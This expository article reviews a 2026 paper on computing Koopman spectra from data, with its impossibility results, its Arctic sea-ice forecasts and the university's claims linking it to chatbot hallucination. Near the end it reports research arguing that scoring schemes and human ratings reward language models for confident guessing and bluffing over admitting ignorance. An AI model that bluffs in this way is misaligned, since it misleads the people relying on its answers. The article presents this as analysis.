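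Steps 4 and 5 treat h(z) as an upper bound on the distance to the spectrum. This is correct for measure-preserving systems but can fail for others, such as the drifting maps of the interval.

The full version of the algorithm also covers other systems, including some dissipative ones, which lose energy. It takes one more input, a known function that turns residuals into upper bounds on the distance, and applies this function to h before choosing the search radius and reporting the error. For the systems in their experiments, Colbrook and colleagues say that one can multiply h by a constant, which they approximate from computed pseudospectra. This approximation is reasonable in practice, but the error bound is only as reliable as the constant.

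### When a condition is missing

Supplementary Algorithms 2 to 5 cover the other cases. If only the bound on steepness is known, Algorithm 2 finds the pseudospectrum by keeping every grid point with h below a fixed ε. Algorithm 3 finds the spectrum by repeating this with ε = 1/n₂ and taking a second limit as n₂ grows.

Without a bound on steepness, the estimates of h can fluctuate as the data grow. If their limit is exactly ε, a simple test of whether h is below ε might keep changing its answer forever. Algorithm 4 therefore leaves a gap between the thresholds for its two answers, as Algorithm 7 does in its test for eigenvalues. With n₂ observables, a grid point enters the output when its estimate is at most ε − 1/n₂, leaves when the estimate is at least ε + 1/(2n₂), and otherwise keeps its last status. Algorithm 5 then lets ε go to zero in a third limit.

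| What is known | Limits for the pseudospectrum | Limits for the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness bound and measure preservation | 1 | 1 |
| Steepness bound only | 1 | 2 |
| Measure preservation only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 3 |

The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) of a problem is the smallest number of successive limits that solves it. The impossibility proofs for the disc and the interval show that the two-limit entries for the spectrum cannot be reduced to 1. For the last entry, Colbrook and colleagues use systems whose states are whole numbers, arranged in chains whose lengths encode an infinite table of zeros and ones. The spectrum then fills the unit disc unless all but finitely many columns contain infinitely many ones, and no procedure with two limits can decide this for every table. Each missing condition therefore raises the SCI by one.

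### Forerunners and related methods

The third matrix comes from residual dynamic mode decomposition, which Colbrook and Alex Townsend introduced in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*. This method was the first to compute spectra and pseudospectra of general Koopman operators from snapshots without spurious values. It can also check EDMD's eigenvalues one by one. According to the 2026 paper, it needs up to three limits to compute the spectrum, or two if the errors in the averages are controlled. The newer algorithm needs fewer limits because it ties N to M and uses h as a search radius.

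An earlier convergent method solves a narrower problem. Korda, Putinar and Mezić (2017), in *Data-driven spectral analysis of the Koopman operator*, worked with measure-preserving, ergodic systems and a single recorded observable. They used the overlaps between the recording and its delayed copies to compute how the observable's strength is spread over the frequencies. The amount of computation does not depend on the dimension of the state space, but the result describes only that observable and may miss parts of the spectrum that the observable does not excite.

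A different choice of observables can remove the first obstacle. In the August 2025 talk, Colbrook presented a method he developed with Nicolas Boullé and Gustav Conradie that uses a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. There, every state x has its own observable k_x, whose overlap with any observable g is the value g(x). The adjoint of K, a companion operator that carries the same information, turns k_x into the observable for F(x). A known formula gives the overlaps between these observables directly from the measured states, so the three matrices need no averaging. The method then needs only a single limit to find the adjoint's pseudospectrum, and every point it reports belongs to that pseudospectrum. One test used a simulation of three-dimensional turbulence with 4,096 numbers per state and only 800 snapshots.

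However, the operator acts on a different set of observables, so its spectrum can differ from the one in the 2026 paper. The second obstacle also remains, because in many such spaces no single-limit algorithm finds the adjoint's spectrum for all smooth, invertible maps of an interval. *Endpoint Koopman Spectral Computation* (2026) extends residual bounds and the counting of limits to other spaces of observables.

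Other recent work applies residuals to related problems. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025), by April Herwig and colleagues, concerns the operators that move probability densities forward in time. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026), by Conradie, Boullé and colleagues, bounds forecast error by what leaves the dictionary at each step. On the doubling map, with a dictionary of the ten observables exp(ix), exp(2ix), exp(4ix), ..., exp(512ix), EDMD forecasts exp(ix) perfectly for nine steps. At the tenth step it predicts zero, so the error is as large as the observable, which equals the bound.

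*Beyond Invariant Dictionary* (2026) looks for the combinations that K keeps within the dictionary. With probability one, randomly sampled data identify exactly these combinations from some sample size onwards. But that size depends on how close the other combinations come to staying inside. Users don't know this beforehand, so the first obstacle returns because they can't tell how many samples they need.

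### The Duffing oscillator

Colbrook and colleagues first compared their algorithm with EDMD on the Duffing oscillator, which has a position x and a velocity y that obey

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −γy + x(1 − x²).

The system behaves like a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys, at x = 1 and x = −1. Without damping (γ = 0), the ball rolls forever and the motion preserves area. With γ = 0.3, it loses energy and almost always spirals into one of the valleys. Each step is 0.3 units of time.

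To build the dictionary, the researchers drew 10,000 starting points from the square where x and y lie between −2 and 2, and followed each for 5 steps. A clustering method placed N centres among these states. Each observable is largest at one centre and decays with distance from it. They then drew fresh snapshots to compute the averages. For the contour maps of ε, they used 500 observables and 50,000 snapshots, and repeated the experiment ten times with different random data. In a separate check with 50 observables, the error of EDMD's matrix fell roughly as 1/√M, as expected from random sampling.

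EDMD produced many spurious eigenvalues with and without damping, and a larger dictionary did not remove them. With the same data and dictionary, the new algorithm's error fell steadily as N grew.

The error in this comparison is the largest residual among all the points a method outputs, averaged over the ten runs. One bad eigenvalue can keep it high, so the result does not mean that all of EDMD's eigenvalues are wrong. The measure also does not penalise missing points. The experiment meets the theorem's conditions only approximately, because the theorem requires a state space that the motion never leaves, and the undamped oscillator carries a state such as (2, 2) straight out of the square.

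### Five further systems

The other comparisons range from a simple periodic flow to a recorded heartbeat. In each case, both methods used the same data and dictionary.

| System | Snapshots | Observables for the pseudospectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Flow past a cylinder | 120 | 50 main flow patterns |
| Lorenz system | 10,000 | 300, from delayed copies of all three coordinates |
| Rössler system | 10,000 | 100 delayed copies of one coordinate |
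| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | 44,499 | 50 delayed copies of the signal |
| Sea surface height | 359 | 250 kernel functions |

EDMD converged only for the cylinder. At a Reynolds number of 100, the flow sheds vortices in a regular cycle of about 24 snapshots, and all its eigenvalues are powers of a single eigenvalue. For such a flow, a modest dictionary can express nearly all of K's output, so EDMD discards very little of it.

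In the other four cases EDMD gave spurious eigenvalues, while the new algorithm's error fell as the dictionary grew. For the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems, the pseudospectra gather around the unit circle, as expected for a continuous spectrum. The ECG shows a tight cluster near 1 and another region near the frequency of the heartbeat. The sea surface data show the yearly cycle near exp(2πi/12).

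These results are weaker evidence than the Duffing test, particularly for the last two data sets, where nobody knows the true spectrum and "convergence" means that the algorithm's own error estimate falls. That estimate can be too optimistic when a dictionary is nearly as large as the data set. With as many independent observables as snapshots, EDMD can fit every later value in the data exactly, so the computed residuals of its eigenvalues are zero even if the eigenvalues are spurious. The sea surface test, with 250 observables and 359 snapshots, is fairly close to that case.

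The sea surface heights are also output from an ocean model that reconstructs past conditions, rather than direct measurements. The supplement dates them from 1950 to the present, but 359 monthly snapshots cover just under thirty years.

### What the user has to supply

The guarantee depends on several things that the data do not provide, including the bound on steepness. For a system known only from recordings, the user has to assume this bound, because the steepest measured pair of states gives only a lower limit. F may be steeper between the measurements.

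The user also has to know the measure, which determines how much each part of the state space counts in the averages. On a disc, the measure is area. For a chaotic system such as Lorenz's, the natural measure is the share of time that a long trajectory spends in each region, and it has no simple formula. The proof uses the bound on steepness to fill in F between measured states, but it assumes that the user can compute averages of known functions over the state space. If the measure is unknown, the user also has to estimate these averages from the recording, and cannot work out from the bound on steepness how long the recording must be.

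The dictionary must eventually be able to approximate every observable. A poor dictionary can go unnoticed because it doesn't always cause large residuals. For the half turn of a circle, a dictionary containing exp(ijx) only for even j gives the eigenvalue 1 with zero residual but never finds −1. As Colbrook and colleagues say, their error bounds let users test a dictionary without setting aside data for forecasts. But the test only checks whether the reported patterns are sound, so a dictionary can pass it while missing half of the spectrum.

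The theorem also assumes that each snapshot records the full state, to any precision the algorithm requires. Colbrook and colleagues leave partial measurements to future work. An ECG records a single voltage, which is not enough to determine the full state of a heart. Delayed copies of the signal may supply some of the missing information, but the instrument's noise still limits the precision. The heart also may not follow one fixed rule throughout a recording, since its rate responds to the rest of the body. Nobody can check from the ECG alone whether the heart preserves any measure or how steep its rule is, so the error bounds in that experiment are estimates, without the theorem's guarantee.

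## The test on Arctic sea ice

Nobody knows the true spectrum of Arctic sea ice or of a heart. But the sea ice model can be tested in a way the electrocardiogram model was not, by fitting it to the earlier part of the record and comparing its forecasts with later satellite observations. Colbrook and colleagues chose the problem partly because forecasting sea ice more than two months ahead is still difficult, and because the loss of ice affects shipping, wildlife and Indigenous communities.

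### From monthly maps to snapshots

The data are monthly satellite maps of sea ice concentration, the share of each patch of sea that ice covers. The maps run from 1979 to 2021. Their grid has 432 by 432 cells, each 25 kilometres on a side, and 97,877 of the cells are sea. The researchers interpolated to fill gaps around the North Pole and three missing months in the 1980s.

A single map is not enough to predict the next, because ice can cover about the same area in early summer, when it is shrinking, as in late autumn, when it is growing. In the main analysis, each state therefore consists of the current map and the previous five, a total of 587,262 numbers. The 43 years of data contain 516 monthly maps, which give 511 such states and 510 snapshots.

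The dictionary has one observable for each snapshot. Each observable is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the past six months exactly match a particular six-month period in the record, and it decreases as the two periods differ more. The model thus describes the present by how closely the past six months resemble each earlier period.

### Seventeen eigenvalues

Colbrook and colleagues ran EDMD on the whole record to find the ice's main patterns, then computed the residual of every eigenvalue. Many of the eigenvalues were spurious, but 17 had small residuals. Residual dynamic mode decomposition could already check eigenvalues this way, so this part of the study tests the residuals rather than the newer algorithm's search for the spectrum.

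One of the 17 eigenvalues is 1, and its mode is a map of the mean ice cover. Eleven others describe the yearly cycle. They are exp(mπi/6) for m = ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±5 and 6, and their modes repeat every 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months. Together, these twelve eigenvalues and their modes can reproduce any sequence of monthly maps that repeats exactly every year. They hold the same information as twelve maps of the average ice in each calendar month. Any working method should find them, so finding them reveals little about the ice.

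The remaining five eigenvalues are more interesting. They lie slightly inside the unit circle, so their patterns fade, and Colbrook and colleagues call them "hidden" because EDMD's spurious eigenvalues surround them. Their mean decay time, after which a pattern has shrunk to 1/e or about 37 per cent of its strength, is 233 months. The size of λ is therefore

exp(−1/233) ≈ 0.9957.

Such a pattern loses 0.43 per cent of its strength each month, so it takes about 161 months, or 13 and a half years, to lose half.

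One of the five patterns fades without oscillating. The other four form two pairs, one with a yearly rhythm and one with a half-yearly rhythm, that fade at about the same rate. Koopman theory predicts these related patterns because the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. Colbrook and colleagues compared the fading rhythms with the products of the slowly fading, non-oscillating pattern and the ordinary seasonal rhythms, and found correlations of about 0.98. An unrelated spurious eigenvalue would fit this relationship only by chance.

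The slow decay is strongest in the Barents and Kara Seas, north of Norway and western Russia. The modes are not at right angles to one another, so a single mode can exceed 100 per cent concentration while others offset it, and the values on the slow decay's map therefore don't measure lost ice. The fading modes also reproduce a known kind of memory in the ice, in which unusual conditions during the autumn growth season can reappear in the next melt season, although the correlation disappears in the winter between.

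Others had already applied Koopman methods to sea ice, for example in *Exponentially decaying modes and long-term prediction of sea ice concentration* (2019). According to Colbrook and colleagues, earlier work found similar decay times around Antarctica but not in the Arctic. They attribute the difference to that work's lack of error bounds, which makes it hard to identify the reliable eigenvalues.

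### A decline that levels off

A pattern with an eigenvalue of size 0.9957 shrinks towards zero, so the model describes ice that is settling into a fixed yearly cycle. Over the 516 months of the record, the pattern falls to about 11 per cent of its starting strength. Taken literally, this means most of the loss it describes had already happened by the end of 2021. But the future of the ice depends on greenhouse gas emissions, which are not in the data, so it is safer to treat the pattern as a summary of those four decades than to assume it will continue.

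Colbrook and colleagues checked whether the decay depends on the period by repeating the calculation for 1980–1999 and 2000–2019. Both periods show a nearly steady decline at broadly the same rate, slightly faster in the second. When they used only 2012–2021, the residuals were generally higher and the positions of the fading eigenvalues shifted, which is unsurprising because ten years is about half of one decay time.

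Colbrook and colleagues have also become more careful about the cause. In the 2025 preprint, they called the trend "strong evidence" of a connection to ice loss from climate change. In the later version, they write that the trend "suggests a connection" that is "likely nuanced", because the real rate of loss has gone up and down while the eigenfunction declines almost steadily. They point out that the two observations are consistent because the full state of the ice is a sum of many modes.

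The decay also shows that the theorem's guarantee does not apply here, because no eigenfunction of a measure-preserving system can decay. The theory further assumes a fixed rule F. In a warming climate, the same six maps of ice may lead to a different seventh map in 2020 than in 1985, because the sea and air have changed. The version of the algorithm for systems that lose energy needs a known function from residuals to distances, which the maps alone do not provide.

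### What the residuals can certify

Residuals are still useful without the theorem, since a small one means that a pattern has nearly followed its eigenvalue from month to month. Their usefulness for judging a forecast depends on the number of months. Colbrook and colleagues also computed the mean and the yearly cycle separately for each decade from the 1980s to the 2010s. They found less ice overall and stronger seasonal contrast in seas such as the Beaufort and the Kara. The largest residual among these modes is 0.048.

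The error after n steps is at most nε, so a residual ε of 0.048 keeps the error below 0.1 for two months. The bound rises to 0.29 after six months and is larger than the pattern itself after 21 months. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 over three years would require a residual below 0.0028. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing at long range when ε is 0.048, although the yearly cycle is more dependable than this suggests, because the bound allows for errors that push in the same direction every month.

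The rule also requires that K never enlarges an observable, which nobody has shown for the ice. It applies to each mode separately, so it does not account for the part of the ice that the chosen modes leave out. The abstract's phrase "long-range forecasts with geographic error bounds" therefore needs a good deal of qualification.

Distinguishing a slow decay from no decay requires an even smaller residual. The eigenvalue 0.9957 is only 0.0043 away from 1, the eigenvalue of a pattern that never changes. It is about 0.006 away from the eigenvalue of an oscillation with a period of 122 years, and a 43-year record would cover only about a third of one cycle. A residual of 0.01 could not rule out either alternative. The paper plots the residuals of the fading modes but does not list their values. The stronger evidence for a decay is that the computed eigenfunction declines in both halves of the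 record.

### As many observables as snapshots

As in the sea surface test, the dictionary is large relative to the data, with 510 observables for 510 snapshots. If the observables are independent, all of EDMD's residuals are zero, and some combination of the observables can match any values chosen for the 510 starting states.

Even an invented cycle that has nothing to do with ice would pass the test. Let λ be exp(2πi/7), which represents a seven-month cycle. The combination whose value at the m-th state is λᵐ follows this cycle exactly through the first 509 snapshots. Only the last snapshot can produce an error, because it leads to a 511th state, where the value cannot be chosen freely. If the value there has size at most 1, the error at that snapshot is at most 2. Averaged over all 510 snapshots, this gives a residual of at most 2/√510, or about 0.09.

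The published plots show large residuals for many eigenvalues, so the calculation must include some step that prevents an exact fit, such as reducing the dictionary. Neither the methods section on sea ice nor the matching part of the supplement describes this step. Colbrook's December 2025 talk cites a separate 2024 paper on residuals when there are fewer snapshots than observables, but the account of the sea ice experiment does not indicate whether it uses that paper's approach.

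Colbrook and colleagues present their error bounds' ability to test a dictionary without held-out data, meaning data not used to fit the model, as a strength. But held-out data would help most when there is one observable per snapshot, as there is here. The invented seven-month cycle would fail at once if someone checked it against months outside the fit.

Colbrook reported such a check for Antarctic ice in the August 2025 talk, using the kernel method developed with Boullé and Conradie. The test used 550 observables and 550 snapshots, and its approximate eigenfunctions were also accurate on future data. It involved a different operator and ocean, so it supports the general approach more than it supports the Arctic residuals.

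### Forecasts three years ahead

The Arctic forecasts provide a check of their own. If x(n) is the map of ice n months after the start, the forecast is

x(n) = Σ λⱼⁿ φⱼ(0) gⱼ,

where the sum runs over the modes with a residual below a threshold. The number φⱼ(0) is the value of an eigenfunction at the start and shows how strongly its pattern is present, while gⱼ is the map of that pattern. Six months ahead, the main yearly rhythm is multiplied by −1, which turns a winter maximum into a summer minimum. Over three years, the slow decay is multiplied by about 0.86.

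Spurious modes must be removed because raising their eigenvalues to powers can magnify them. A false eigenvalue of 1.02 makes its pattern grow by only 2% in one month but doubles it in 35 months. Colbrook and colleagues sort the residuals by size and set the threshold at the "elbow", where the curve bends upwards.

The researchers made 132 three-year forecasts, one starting in each month from 2005 to 2015. Each forecast used only data from 1979 up to the month before it began. They compared their method with dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a simpler relative of EDMD that here used the past six maps themselves as its dictionary. They also compared it with two baselines, the average of all earlier years for the same calendar month and the map from the same month a year before. The new method had smaller errors than DMD, particularly at long range.

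It is difficult to say how much of this gain comes from the residuals, because the DMD forecast both keeps its spurious modes and uses a different dictionary. A forecast with the new dictionary and no threshold would separate the two effects.

The baselines also leave out an obvious option, a straight-line trend for each grid cell and calendar month. The average of all earlier years overestimates the ice because the ice pack is shrinking, and last year's map reflects that year's weather. A trend would avoid the first problem and much of the second. Beating it would show that the modes capture more than the seasons and a steady decline.

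### Finding the edge of the ice

The second test scores forecasts only on which cells contain ice. A cell counts as open water if its ice concentration is below 15 per cent, the usual definition of the ice edge. The score is the percentage of cells that a forecast classifies correctly, for forecasts one to six months ahead from 2012 to 2020. It includes only the region where ice has occurred in the month in question, so tropical seas do not inflate it.

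Colbrook and colleagues compared their Koopman model with IceNet and SEAS5. IceNet is a neural network that Andersson and colleagues published in the 2021 paper *Seasonal Arctic sea ice forecasting with probabilistic deep learning*. SEAS5 is a physical forecasting model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Koopman model was more accurate than both at every range beyond one month, and its advantage grew with the length of the forecast.

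The differences are small in absolute terms. In the 2025 preprint, Colbrook and colleagues plotted the average scores on a scale from 93 to 96 per cent, and the gains for each calendar month on a scale that ends at 2.5 percentage points. A gain of one point can still matter to a ship. If the region covers 10 million square kilometres, one point is 100,000 square kilometres, or 160 grid cells, and most of the cells where the forecasts differ are likely to lie near the ice edge.

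All the models perform worst in summer. How much ice survives depends heavily on its thickness at the start of the melt season, which maps of ice concentration don't show. The Koopman model's advantage over SEAS5 is also largest in summer. The researchers found no clear link between the Koopman model's accuracy and El Niño.

The Koopman model is almost as accurate six months ahead as it is one month ahead. Colbrook and colleagues attribute this to small residuals, which keep the patterns coherent for longer. It could also be that the forecasts consist mainly of patterns that barely weaken in six months. The slow decay loses only 2.5 per cent of its strength in that time, and the yearly cycle loses nothing. Such forecasts would make little use of the latest weather, so they would be about equally accurate at any range. They would have no special advantage one month ahead, when current conditions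 matter most, but would overtake other models as those conditions lose their influence.

If this is right, the test shows that a well-fitted seasonal cycle with a slow trend is hard to improve on for forecasts six months ahead. That is useful to forecasters, but weaker evidence for the theory of Koopman spectra. Comparing against the trend baseline would help here too.

### A second on a laptop

The two models differ much more in size and training time than in accuracy. Colbrook and colleagues report that IceNet has 44 million trainable weights and takes more than a day to train on a graphics processor. Their own model has at most 510 observables, which gives a matrix of 510 × 510 = 260,100 entries, and trains on a laptop in under a second. It has about 170 times fewer parameters and trains at least 80,000 times faster.

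The parameter count understates the model's size. To make a forecast, the model compares the present with every stored half-year, so it needs the whole record of 516 maps, or about 50 million numbers. The modes are also fitted to the data, and their 17 maps of 97,877 cells contain another 1.7 million numbers. The model does save training time, however, so a researcher can refit it every month or test a hundred dictionaries in a couple of minutes.

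A day on one graphics processor is not a large expense for a forecasting centre. The savings would matter more to someone who needs many models, for instance to compare the ice in dozens of climate simulations.

### How strong were the rivals, and how blind was the test?

The University of Cambridge announced that the researchers could "outperform current leading AI models at a fraction of the cost". The published comparison includes only one AI model, IceNet, which was five years old at the time of the announcement. SEAS5, also in the comparison, uses physical equations. Colbrook and colleagues call IceNet state of the art for six-month forecasts, but they include no sea ice network from 2022 or later. Their results therefore support only the narrower claim that the Koopman model beat IceNet and SEAS5 in forecasts more than one month ahead for the years 2012 to 2020.

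The researchers took both rivals' scores from the IceNet paper, so the comparison is easy to trace. They do not state which years of data they used to train their own model for the ice-edge test. If they refitted it every month, as they did for the three-year forecasts, it used more recent ice data than a network trained once on data from before 2012. Because the Arctic is changing fast, this alone could give their model an advantage.

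A related concern is that the choice of dictionary differs between tests. In the 2025 preprint, Colbrook and colleagues named only the bell-shaped observables with six months of maps, and tested ten-year forecasts from 72 starting months. Slides from both of Colbrook's 2025 talks show a model built on data from 2005 to 2015 and tested on 2016 to 2020. The later version of the paper uses a different family of observables for three-year forecasts from 132 starting months. For the ice edge it uses a third family, with up to 60 "adaptively chosen" delays, so the model can use five years of maps.

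The ice-edge test covered the same years, 2012 to 2020, in both versions of the paper. The method changed during review, which is normal, as referees often ask for new tests. Anyone who tries several dictionaries and keeps the one that does best on the test years will overestimate how well it does on new years. The paper does not say that this happened, but it also describes no separate set of years for choosing the observables or the delays. The threshold is less of a worry, because the elbow depends only on residuals from the training data. The gains are a few percentage points at most, so even a small bias from choosing on the test years could account for part of the lead.

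Colbrook and colleagues write that their method also performs well with other numbers of delays, which suggests that the results do not depend on one lucky setting. Their code is public, and satellites have kept recording the ice since the data set ended in 2021. It would be easy to run the published model unchanged on the years from 2022 onwards and compare it with a simple trend and a recent neural network to see how much of its advantage remains.

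## What the result says about AI in general

The University of Cambridge presented the work as a result about AI as a whole. According to its announcement, there are problems "that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve", and the research may also explain why chatbots drift and invent facts. The theorems confirm the first claim for a narrow kind of problem, but the paper does not test the claim about chatbots.

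### Even the most powerful AI

The proofs restrict only the data a procedure reads, so they apply to any AI, however large or capable, even one that designs its own experiments.

The theorem applies only when someone has to infer the spectrum of an unknown rule from measurements. A mathematical conjecture is different because its statement contains all the data. Settling it takes only reasoning, which the theorem does not restrict. A general algorithm may use any rule to turn its readings into an answer, so in this framework it can settle a conjecture at once. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, as AFP reported in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Such a result neither contradicts nor tests the Cambridge theorem. The same is true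 of success at chess, where the board shows everything a player needs to know.

Extra knowledge about a system can also remove the limit. Equations help most, because one can often use them to calculate a bound on steepness and check whether the system preserves volume. A symmetry can also be enough. Suppose a continuous, invertible, volume-preserving map of the disc is known to have rotational symmetry, meaning that rotating the disc before a step has the same effect as rotating it afterwards. Such a map can only turn each ring by some angle. If every ring turns by the same fraction p/q of a full turn, in lowest terms, the spectrum consists of q evenly spaced points on the unit circle, one of which is 1. Otherwise, the spectrum is the whole circle.

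A procedure can then find, at each stage, the smallest q that still fits the readings, and output the corresponding q points. If the map is a turn by p/q, the readings eventually rule out every smaller q. If it isn't such a turn, they rule out one q after another, and the output fills the circle. The procedure therefore converges for every map with this symmetry, without any bound on steepness. The adversary from the disc proof doesn't work here, because its deformations break the symmetry.

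The University also suggests that the results may help developers tell whether their problem is solvable and save "time, effort or AI tokens". This works for developers who know which assumptions their system meets, but recordings alone do not show that. Whether a problem is unsolvable also depends on how many successive limits a method may take. Three are enough to find the spectrum of every continuous system in the study's setting, although nobody can complete even one limit in finite time.

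Colbrook says in the announcement that AI researchers often assume learning will eventually work if they collect enough data. *How more data can hurt* (Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius, 2024) provides separate evidence that this can be wrong. It reports that extra data could make models perform worse in next-generation reservoir computing, a popular way to learn a system's rule from recordings. That weakness belongs to one family of methods, and users can try to repair it. The Cambridge theorem covers every method, but only for certain classes of systems.

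### From sentences to trajectories

Colbrook and colleagues connect their results to language models in a short passage of their introduction. A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and adding it to the text. The researchers treat words as a state space and a sentence as a trajectory through it, and note that others have linked this kind of step-by-step prediction to Koopman operators. Their adversarial systems often have a continuous spectrum, which is typical of chaos. In chaotic systems, short forecasts can be accurate while long ones fail, because tiny initial differences grow. Small changes to a prompt can likewise lead a language model to a very different answer. The researchers write that their results may therefore help explain why models that write one token at a time have trouble staying accurate over long outputs.

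The University of Cambridge goes further than this cautious suggestion and writes that the same instability may explain why chatbots "confidently fabricate facts".

The paper's theorems are not about language models, and its experiments are on oscillators, fluids, a heartbeat and the sea. The argument for applying the result to AI in general rests on a resemblance that is weaker than it looks, because the adversarial systems in the main proofs are not chaotic. On the disc, the map on which a procedure finally fails returns every state to its starting point after two steps, so watching a state for two steps is enough to forecast it forever. On the interval, every state between the endpoints drifts towards 1. On the torus, the spectrum is continuous and neighbouring circles slide apart, but the gap between them grows only in proportion to time, whereas in chaotic motion it would keep doubling.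 A procedure fails on these systems because the details that matter always lie where it has not yet measured, not because small errors grow.

It is also unclear whether the language model in the comparison is the dynamical system or the learner. If it is the system, its rule is known, because the developer has all its weights and can run it from any text. If it is the learner, it learns from human writing to predict the next token, not to find a spectrum, and an error such as a wrong date of birth is not a missing point of a spectrum.

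Colbrook and colleagues think their approach extends to other kinds of learning, including several types of neural network. But each extension needs its own "sudden change" lemma, a proof that the right answer can change drastically without any change to the data already read. The paper has no such lemma for language. To state one, someone would first have to define the class of possible languages or worlds, the quantity a chatbot should learn from them, and what it may read.

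Strictly, the impossibility theorem does not apply to a model with a fixed window, which reads only a limited number of the latest tokens. Such a model has finitely many states, and for finite state spaces Colbrook and colleagues classify finding the spectrum as a problem that a procedure can solve with complete error control. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows. If the model always picks the most probable token, its text must eventually repeat, and its Koopman operator has eigenvalues but no continuous spectrum. The number of windows is so large that this does not help in practice, and nobody could tell a very long cycle from chaos. Still, any explanation of chatbot errors would have to come from how such models behave over realistic lengths, which the theorem does not address.

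Even if a chatbot really were sensitive to small changes in its prompt, that would not be the same as hallucination. A weather forecast is wrong when it departs from what the weather does, but a question put to a chatbot can have many true answers. Two slightly different prompts may therefore produce very different answers that are both right. A model may also give the same false answer however one phrases the question.

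### Chaos inside language models

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in language models directly. In *Chaos in reason*, they made small random changes to the vectors of numbers that represent a prompt, then let the model write from each version without further randomness. They compared the texts and the model's internal states. Neighbouring runs moved apart in sudden jumps separated by quieter stretches, but stayed within a bounded region. The researchers see this combination as a sign of chaos.

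They also traced which parts of the network are responsible. The attention layers, which let each token draw on the others, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, both enlarge small differences. Normalisation, which keeps the internal numbers within a certain range, and the residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, counteract this. One plausible reason for the jumps is that a small difference doesn't change the text until it changes which token scores highest, after which the two runs continue from different texts.

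*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that small, harmless changes to the input can change a model's output considerably. So there is good evidence for the sensitivity that Colbrook and colleagues mention. But the distance between two runs does not show whether either output is true. To test the hypothesis about hallucination, researchers would have to measure sensitivity and accuracy together and check whether false statements are more common where runs that start close together diverge faster.

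A language model's internal state can be chaotic without the chaos showing in its text. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, running in a loop that fed its output back as continuous numbers instead of chosen words. In one run of 2,000 steps, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle throughout, while the model's internal state moved chaotically. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so tiny differences between two internal states doubled about every eight steps on average.

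Repetition is a common way for long outputs to fail, and it is nearly the opposite of chaotic divergence. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models, at different temperatures, which set how random the choice of each token is. The models wrote coherent text only within a narrow band of temperatures, and for some prompts at no temperature. They got stuck in loops below the band and became incoherent above it. Larger models needed a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop. A small reasoning model did best on school mathematics problems at its maker's recommended temperature of 0.6, and at lower temperatures it repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens.

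Farid reviewed about 200 papers and marked every parallel between language models and dynamical systems as proved, measured or conjectured. Farid also notes a weakness in the comparison, which is that a model's state while it writes is the whole text so far. That text grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and statements about loops or attractors describe only the most recent tokens. Colbrook and colleagues' picture of words as states leaves out the earlier text, though the same word can have quite different continuations depending on what came before it.

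### Why chatbots guess

Many hallucinations appear too early in an answer to be caused by drift, the build-up of errors over a long response. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong within the first five characters.

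Their explanation starts from a comparison between writing statements and judging them. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays E is far larger, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Any language model can serve as a judge that accepts a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/E. The judge's test is an even mix of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training data, and false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

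share of false output ≥ 2 · (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training data. It is small when the model has learned the overall proportions well.

The proof is short. Each false statement that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E. Wrongly accepted statements are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The judge may also reject valid statements. The model must give rejected statements a total probability within δ of their total in the training data. The valid statements among them have a probability of at most 1/E each, so at most V/E together, and the rest of the total goes to false statements.

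When facts follow no pattern, no judge can do well on those missing from the training data. The number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. The argument doesn't depend on the model writing one token after another, so it doesn't require trajectories or chaos. It also doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, although it is a poor model of language.

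Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If the tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the main tests rather than adding special tests for hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their ratings also rewards bluffing.

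*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another account of hallucination, by Xu and colleagues (2024), that is closer in spirit to the Cambridge theorem. They define hallucination as a disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and they prove that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. The same survey also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If a model has such a signal and still bluffs, it does so because its training taught it to answer anyway, not because it strayed along a trajectory.

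The Cambridge hypothesis is more plausible for errors that build up over a long answer. But these errors may have a simpler cause, called snowballing, in which an early mistake stays in the text and the model goes on to write sentences that fit it. Kalai and colleagues list this explanation among other researchers' proposals.

### Other proofs that learning can fail

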